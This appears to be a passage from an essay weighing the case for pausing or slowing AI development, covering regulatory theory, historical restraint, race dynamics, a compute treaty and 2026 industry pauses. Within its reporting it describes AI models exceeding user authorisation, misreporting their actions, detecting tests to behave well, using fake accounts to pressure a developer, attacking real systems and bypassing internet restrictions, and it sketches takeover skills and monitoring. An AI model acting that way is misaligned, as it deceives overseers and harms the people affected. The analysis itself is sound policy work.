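Koh and Sanguanmoo consider a very wide range of taxes and caps that a regulator could impose without knowing how much of the harm the developer ignores or what the developer has learned privately. They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best result in the worst case. In each period the regulator uses what it currently knows to work out how far it would take the technology if it were in charge, and forbids the developer to go further. The developer pays nothing as long as it stays within the limit. The regulator raises the limit after good news and holds it in place after bad news.

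If the developer knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no policy can do better than the regulator's own plan. If the developer knows more, it may choose to go slower than the limit. Because it worries less about harm than society does, any news bad enough to slow it down would worry society even more. In the example, the developer would expect to lose money in a given year only if the chance of harm were above 77 percent, while society would expect to lose above 25 percent. Under a limit, the developer's private knowledge can therefore only improve the result. A tax is less reliable, because a reckless developer may pay it and carry on, while a careful one with good news may hold back unnecessarily.

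Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among the policies with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. Under another policy, a developer might stop early or press ahead to make the regulator change the rules. Their results still hold if people can also make the technology safer over time, for example through alignment research.

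The theorems identify the best kind of rule but not how strict it should be. They assume that the regulator wants what is best for society, whereas Gieringer would expect it to set the limit too low to avoid blame. The case for starting small also assumes that a small trial does less harm than a large one. This is true of most technologies, but Yudkowsky and Soares deny it for superintelligence because they think a single system would be enough to kill everyone. Amodei's proposal to slow the improvement of AI models resembles a speed limit, except that the companies would have a large say in setting it. In the theorems' model, a developer that ignores part of the harm would set its own limit too high.

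Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because people have learned a great deal from more powerful systems, which haven't caused significant harm. This is a fair point in favour of learning by building, since researchers with only GPT-4 to study would know much less about how capable models deceive people. But harmless experience with such models is weak evidence about systems that could overpower people.

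### What companies and testers learned in 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low, up from very low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the low rating partly on experience with earlier models, which is a practical use of the argument for learning by building. Among other limitations, it notes that a model's abilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Either would make experience with earlier models a less reliable guide.

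Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this reasoning for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight, since they worked only from the internal version of the report.

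Accelerationists can fairly say that outside experts with no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic agreed that its models posed little danger. But if the models were safe mainly because they were weak, they will become less safe as they grow more capable, unless the safeguards improve too. So advocates of caution can accept METR's conclusion and still see it as a warning about more capable models.

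METR published a second review in November, about the risk that AI will speed up AI research. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The review appeared almost four months after that date, which is fast for an outside review but slow if a company's models are improving every month.

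METR received a large amount of private data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the assessment, Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Even researchers who had seen all of the evidence remained quite uncertain about what it meant. The people who build a system may learn a lot from it, but governments and the public can't check what the builders learned if it stays inside the company.

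OpenAI provided a better example of learning in time. At the end of September 2026, it confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to use it in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, the following month. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than the previous one in two tests, one of whether it stayed within what a user had authorised and the other of whether it truthfully reported what it had done.

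OpenAI found the problem before the public used the model and cancelled the launch, which is how Wildavsky would want trial and error to work. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. But a newer model had turned out less trustworthy than an older one, so developers can't assume that behaviour improves with ability. And OpenAI could act only because GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests, whereas a model that detected the tests and behaved well during them would have passed.

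Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly had software that detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions only during them. Researchers discovered this by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. AI testers can also try to make their tests more like real use, but this can be dangerous. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, the model pressured a real software developer to approve harmful code.

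Newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. Developers may have noticed a fault and corrected it through better training, or the models may have recognised that they were being tested, in which case the fault may remain despite the more reassuring results. Repeating the same test can't settle the disagreement, because good results would fit both explanations.

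Geoffrey Irving expects several basic debates about AI safety to stay open until it is too late to change course. He is chief scientist at Resolution, a new non-profit, and previously held the same position at the UK AI Security Institute after working on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at about 50 percent and wants AI development paused now. He doesn't claim that the figure is precise, and uses it to express how unsettled these debates are.

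Irving thinks an AI could kill everyone with just four skills: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordination between many agents. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises his essay, he considers these very close to what AI companies already train their models to do. He told the careers charity 80,000 Hours in an interview that a careful analysis would probably show that the right time to slow down has already passed. Reed, who interviewed him, writes that Irving expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. If he is right, experience with today's models will be a poor guide to those later models, for which people will need guidance most.

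Irving's case for acting before the debates end would be almost as strong at 10 percent as at 50. A sceptic could object to the higher figure because people tend to say 50 percent when they don't know. MIRI, which considers the risk much higher than Irving does, warns against thinking that a lottery ticket has even odds because it must either win or lose.

It is harder to say what people would learn during a pause. If the debates will stay open until dangerous systems exist, waiting might not settle them either. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, waiting is worthwhile only if people learn more over time or the technology becomes safer. Irving hopes that researchers would use the time to find out which safety methods they can trust. A pause would help if they can do this with today's models. But if they need to study somewhat more capable models, a complete halt would delay their work too, and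 limiting development to a slow pace would be better.

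## Whether slowing AI could work, and at what cost

Many people who accept that advanced AI is dangerous doubt that slowing it down would work, or that the extra time for safety researchers would justify the drawbacks. They may think that nobody can hold a technology back, or that a rival would take the lead. Others fear whoever would enforce a slowdown more than they fear AI.

### Does technology follow a fixed path?

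In *The future of AI is already written*, an essay for their company Mechanize, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect humanity to develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses. They compare civilisation to a stream that will reach the bottom of a valley even if people put barriers in its way. They also think AI will eventually replace human workers altogether, because a machine that needs no human help will outcompete one that does.

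Their main evidence is that people often invent the same thing independently. In 1886, Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same way of smelting aluminium without knowing of each other's work. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Whole societies have also arrived at similar technologies and institutions. The Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for over 10,000 years, yet in 1519 Hernán Cortés found irrigated farms, street grids, tax officials and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which people find soon after it becomes possible.

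This is good evidence about what happens when many people are free to look for an invention, but much weaker evidence about what happens when governments forbid one, particularly one that is hard to hide. Bell could build a telephone in a workshop, but training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips that very few companies can make.

Barnett and colleagues reply that people restrain a technology easily only when they have a substitute, as coal and gas can replace nuclear power. They think nuclear weapons are the right test, because they have no substitute. But treaties and pressure from allies considerably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, without eliminating them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

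The essay also concedes that delay may be possible, and denies only that humanity can forgo a transformative technology forever. Most supporters of a pause can accept that, since they want to build advanced AI later and more safely. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, Drago argues that people have steered technology before and can still choose which kinds of AI to develop first. Another critic, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, points out that humanity may become better at coordinating, so its past failures may be a poor guide to the future.

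### Four cases of restraint

Human reproductive cloning is the clearest case of restraint that has held. Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, and dozens of countries then banned the cloning of people, though the United States never passed a federal ban. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so the technique works in primates, but nobody has shown that a cloned human has been born. Cloning was easy to give up, however. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and, as Barnett and colleagues point out, a country that cloned its best scientists would wait decades for any advantage. Few people want a cloned child, whereas AI companies already have paying customers.

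The pause on recombinant DNA research was short. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that might create dangerous microbes by joining genes from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. About 140 of them met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. American officials issued detailed rules in 1976, and by 1982 diabetics could buy insulin made by engineered bacteria.

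This is a useful precedent because the pause had a clear purpose and the scientists used it to work out safeguards. It lasted about seven months and doesn't seem to have delayed medical progress much. But most of the researchers worked in universities, knew each other and had no large business to protect. They could also guard against escapes by using weakened strains that die outside the laboratory, and nobody has an equivalent safeguard for a superintelligence.

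Restraint on nuclear power has done more harm. American regulators approved no new reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012. Safety rules and public fear after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 were partly responsible, though orders had already collapsed because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Germany closed eight reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and the last three in 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the German policy was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly from air pollution by the coal plants that replaced much of the lost power.

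Golden rice contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Its inventors announced it in 2000, when a lack of vitamin A was blinding an estimated 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, about half of whom died within twelve months. The Philippines approved it for farming only in 2021, and a court revoked the approval in 2024. In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had already lost at least 1.4 million years of life because of the delay. They assumed the rice was ready to plant. But the first version contained too little beta-carotene to help much, and some later plants gave poor yields, so regulation and protest probably caused only part of the delay.

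These cases show that people can restrain a technology and keep restraining it even when doing so causes deaths. They also support Barnett and colleagues on one point, since none of the four technologies offered a quick and overwhelming advantage to whoever abandoned the restraint, whereas AI might.

### If one side stops and the other doesn't

The usual argument for racing is that if the first country to build AGI could dominate everyone else, neither the United States nor China could risk letting the other build it first. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) models this as a game. The table shows how good each outcome is for one side. Higher numbers are better, and only their order is supposed to matter.

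| What this side does | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back (both versions) | 3 | 0 |
| Races, according to supporters of racing | 4 | 2 |
| Races, according to the paper | 3 | 1 |

On the supporters' numbers, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back.

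Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower value to a race between the two sides because it makes several disasters more likely, including war. A country that expects its enemy to gain permanent control has a reason to attack first. Solving alignment would not remove that reason, and a race leaves too little time for treaties and laws. A race would also weaken safety research. If each generation of AI lasts half as long, researchers have half as long to study it, and a test that reveals danger is of little use to a developer who would lose the race by stopping.

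Winning an AI race may not bring domination, which would lower the value of racing alone. A country might need a lead of many model generations to dominate, and a rival could steal or copy its model or sabotage its data centre.

With these changes, a side whose rival holds back does equally well by racing or holding back. But by the paper's numbers, racing is better if the rival races, so a government unsure of its rival would race. The paper's case therefore depends on its further claim that each side can influence the other through agreements or threats.

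A slightly different assumption makes the case much stronger. A country racing alone may also build a misaligned AI, so suppose racing alone is worth only 2. Each side should then hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and the players most need evidence about each other. Declaring a race would then itself be harmful, because it makes the rival more likely to race too.

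In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum denied that a race between countries had begun, pointing out that governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and that researchers still moved between countries. Competition between companies, at least, is now hard to deny. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

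A lead of that size allows only a short delay. A country that waited nine years, the best delay in one case under Bostrom's formula, would lose its lead unless its rivals slowed down too.

People who agree that advanced AI is dangerous disagree about whether one company should stop first. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) criticises the demand that careful companies "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" whatever their competitors do. He prefers a global pause. If that fails, he wants careful companies to have a lead over their competitors, which they would not have if they stopped now. They could use that lead to do safety research at the last moment, when they can study systems close to superintelligence.

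*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a conditional unilateral pause. A company stops improving its models, moves its researchers to alignment and products, and resumes if no other company follows. It would then lose only some of its lead. Irving admits that companies may be less willing to promise this than a simple pause, since managers would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were following.

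The other option is for great powers to deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too close, as Hendrycks and two co-authors proposed in 2025. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time but could also start a war, especially if data centres became so secure that only missiles could stop the work inside. A country might also bomb a site because it wrongly believed that it housed a forbidden project.

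### Fear of the enforcers

Thiel thinks an agreement by every country to stop would be the greatest danger. In an interview with The New York Times in June 2025 and in lectures in San Francisco that autumn, he argued in biblical terms that the Antichrist would come to power by talking constantly about Armageddon and offering safety from it. In secular terms, he fears that people frightened of AI, nuclear war or climate change will accept a world government with the power to stop science. Nobody could escape such a government by moving abroad, and no foreign rival could defeat it or show that another system worked better.

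This fear has some basis. In a 2019 paper Bostrom considered worldwide surveillance as a defence against inventions that might let one person destroy a city. But Thiel's argument assumes that a body enforcing one specific prohibition would come to govern more generally. International inspectors have checked nuclear sites for more than sixty years without governing the countries they visit. Thiel also co-founded Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armies and police forces, so he presumably accepts that some powerful state tools can be kept within limits.

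Bostrom has a more practical set of worries. He lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Most of them fall into five groups:

- The timing may be wrong. If a pause comes early and seems pointless, people may refuse a later one that they need, and if nothing terrible happens, they may stop listening to warnings.
- The work may move to secret projects, less careful countries or the armed forces, where outsiders can see less of it.
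- The rules may produce paperwork without safety, or a recession that makes people more hostile to each other.
- Chips and algorithms may keep improving, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends.
- Enforcement may require a system of control that turns totalitarian, or the pause may never end.

Bostrom gives no probabilities, and some of these outcomes exclude each other. For example, a pause cannot both drive AI development into secret laboratories and stop it forever. He also accepts that even a failed campaign could do some good, such as attracting money to safety research. The list is most useful for testing specific proposals. A two-month halt to large training runs by two countries, with inspectors in their data centres, would avoid many of the problems of a permanent global ban.

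Accelerationists worry most that a pause would become permanent. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* cites human cloning and the editing of inheritable genes, where nobody knows whether the bans will ever end. Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers mentioned earlier, thinks a halt is unlikely to last extremely long. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (KatjaGrace, 2026), she compares the worry to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put it out, in case you can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people will probably remember that they want it. The temporary pause on recombinant DNA research supports her view, and the ban on human cloning is only weak evidence against it, since few people want cloning.

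wolajacy, who fears that investors would be hard to win back after a pause, thinks only two forces drive AI forward, cheaper chips and growing investment. Without the investment, only the slow improvement of chips would remain. The companies' accounts give this some support. According to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, OpenAI had revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 but an operating loss of $12.3 billion. Investors cover such losses because they expect better models.

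But Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter was over $11.5 billion, and it could still sell its existing models during a halt to training. Investors also abandoned AI in the 1970s and again around 1990, and they came back both times. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years, the same budget would buy 16 times as much after a decade. wolajacy's argument therefore gives much better reason to expect a long delay than a permanent loss.

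Tyranny could also arise without a slowdown. If one company or government builds a superintelligence that obeys it, its leaders may need nobody else's cooperation. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has a similar fear but draws a different conclusion. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026), he considers the concentration of AI in a few companies the real danger, and Meta is speeding up. More competitors would help if many of them stayed roughly equal, but not if the first to automate its own research left the rest behind.

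### A treaty and how to check it

The most detailed plan for a long halt comes from MIRI's technical governance team. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement that bound only those two countries might last a couple of years.

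The agreement would limit the total number of calculations used in a training run. Any run above 10²⁴ would be illegal, and any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is about a quarter of what was used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build narrow systems such as those that drive cars.

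To check that everyone complies, the coalition would:

- find existing AI chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers;
- track new chips from the factory onwards;
- require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored building;
- station inspectors there to confirm whether the chips are running old models or training new ones.

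The limit of 16 chips makes cheating slow. By a rough calculation, 16 H100s working at half their top speed would need about a week to perform 10²² calculations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone who hid a thousand chips could reach the upper limit of 10²⁴ in under two weeks, so the coalition would need to find nearly every large collection of chips.

Slowing AI would also require restricting research, which is the hardest part to accept and to verify. Each year, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability to about a third of what it was. After five years at that rate, a training run within the legal limit could achieve what now takes 243 times as much computing. Bostrom worries that such gains would make progress explosive once development resumed, and Scher and colleagues would ban the research that produces them. They think only thousands or tens of thousands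 of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and protect those who report violations.

The history of arms control suggests that the chip rules would work better than the research rules. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. The Soviet Union had also signed a 1972 ban on biological weapons that had no inspections, and it then ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Large data centres are hard to hide, so inspectors could check the chips in them as they checked missiles, but new ideas for training AI are even easier to hide than germs.

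The halt might last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems. If sanctions failed to stop a country outside the agreement, members could disrupt its project by other means. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks, which include lost benefits, the end of America's lead, and powers that governments could abuse. They think the alternative is worse, because between one and ten people might then control a superintelligence. Their comparison is strongest if superintelligence is close and would obey its owners. It does little to address Thiel's fear that the safeguards would fail once the system of control existed.

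They admit that governments don't yet want such an agreement, and the plan may already be getting out of date. It aims to stop AI development before AI can automate AI research, since after that governments would have to control how models are used as well as how they are trained. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was already starting to build its successors across the industry.

### What happened in 2026

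On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. A month earlier, its models had attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. OpenAI had resumed part of the work by then but was still holding back its largest planned training run. Yicai reported that the company also introduced a monitoring system meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, which uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the activity it monitors. Some observers suspected that the pause was marketing or an excuse for disappointing results, and outsiders had no good way to tell whether they were right.

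The second pause was broader. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an agent in training bypassed the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models, and stopped using them with tools. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's own account from November 2026, says the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. The company now trains these models without live internet access and can halt one within 35 seconds.

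These pauses show that a company will sometimes stop while its competitors continue. OpenAI used them to fix particular faults and then resumed, as the biologists did in 1975. But the pauses lasted days or weeks and followed embarrassing incidents, so they are weak evidence that a company would give up a year's lead because of a danger it had only predicted.

Without an incident to prompt it, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this delay very substantial. Because the company's other research continues, Lifland estimates that the delay will put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. He is more impressed by a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to improve later ones. If companies waited 60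 to 90 days each time, he expects the full automation of AI research to arrive about two months later. His estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty, but they show that the length of a pause can be a misleading guide to how much it slows AI progress. None of these measures comes close to providing the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord supports steps similar to his proposal for independent evaluators inside each company. He also welcomes a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. Auditors and a hotline could give rivals in an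 assurance game the evidence they need, but neither limits how fast anyone builds AI.

An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for officials to examine leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated explicitly that it created no licensing requirement. In practice, the government has gone further. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a de facto licensing system.

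So a government can stop the release of a leading model within days, without a treaty or a world state. But companies remained free to train stronger models, so the block did little about an AI that becomes dangerous inside the laboratory. The episode also gives libertarians a reason to worry. The Information reported that by early November the administration was refusing to disclose how the scheme worked, so companies and the public could not tell what a model must do to pass.
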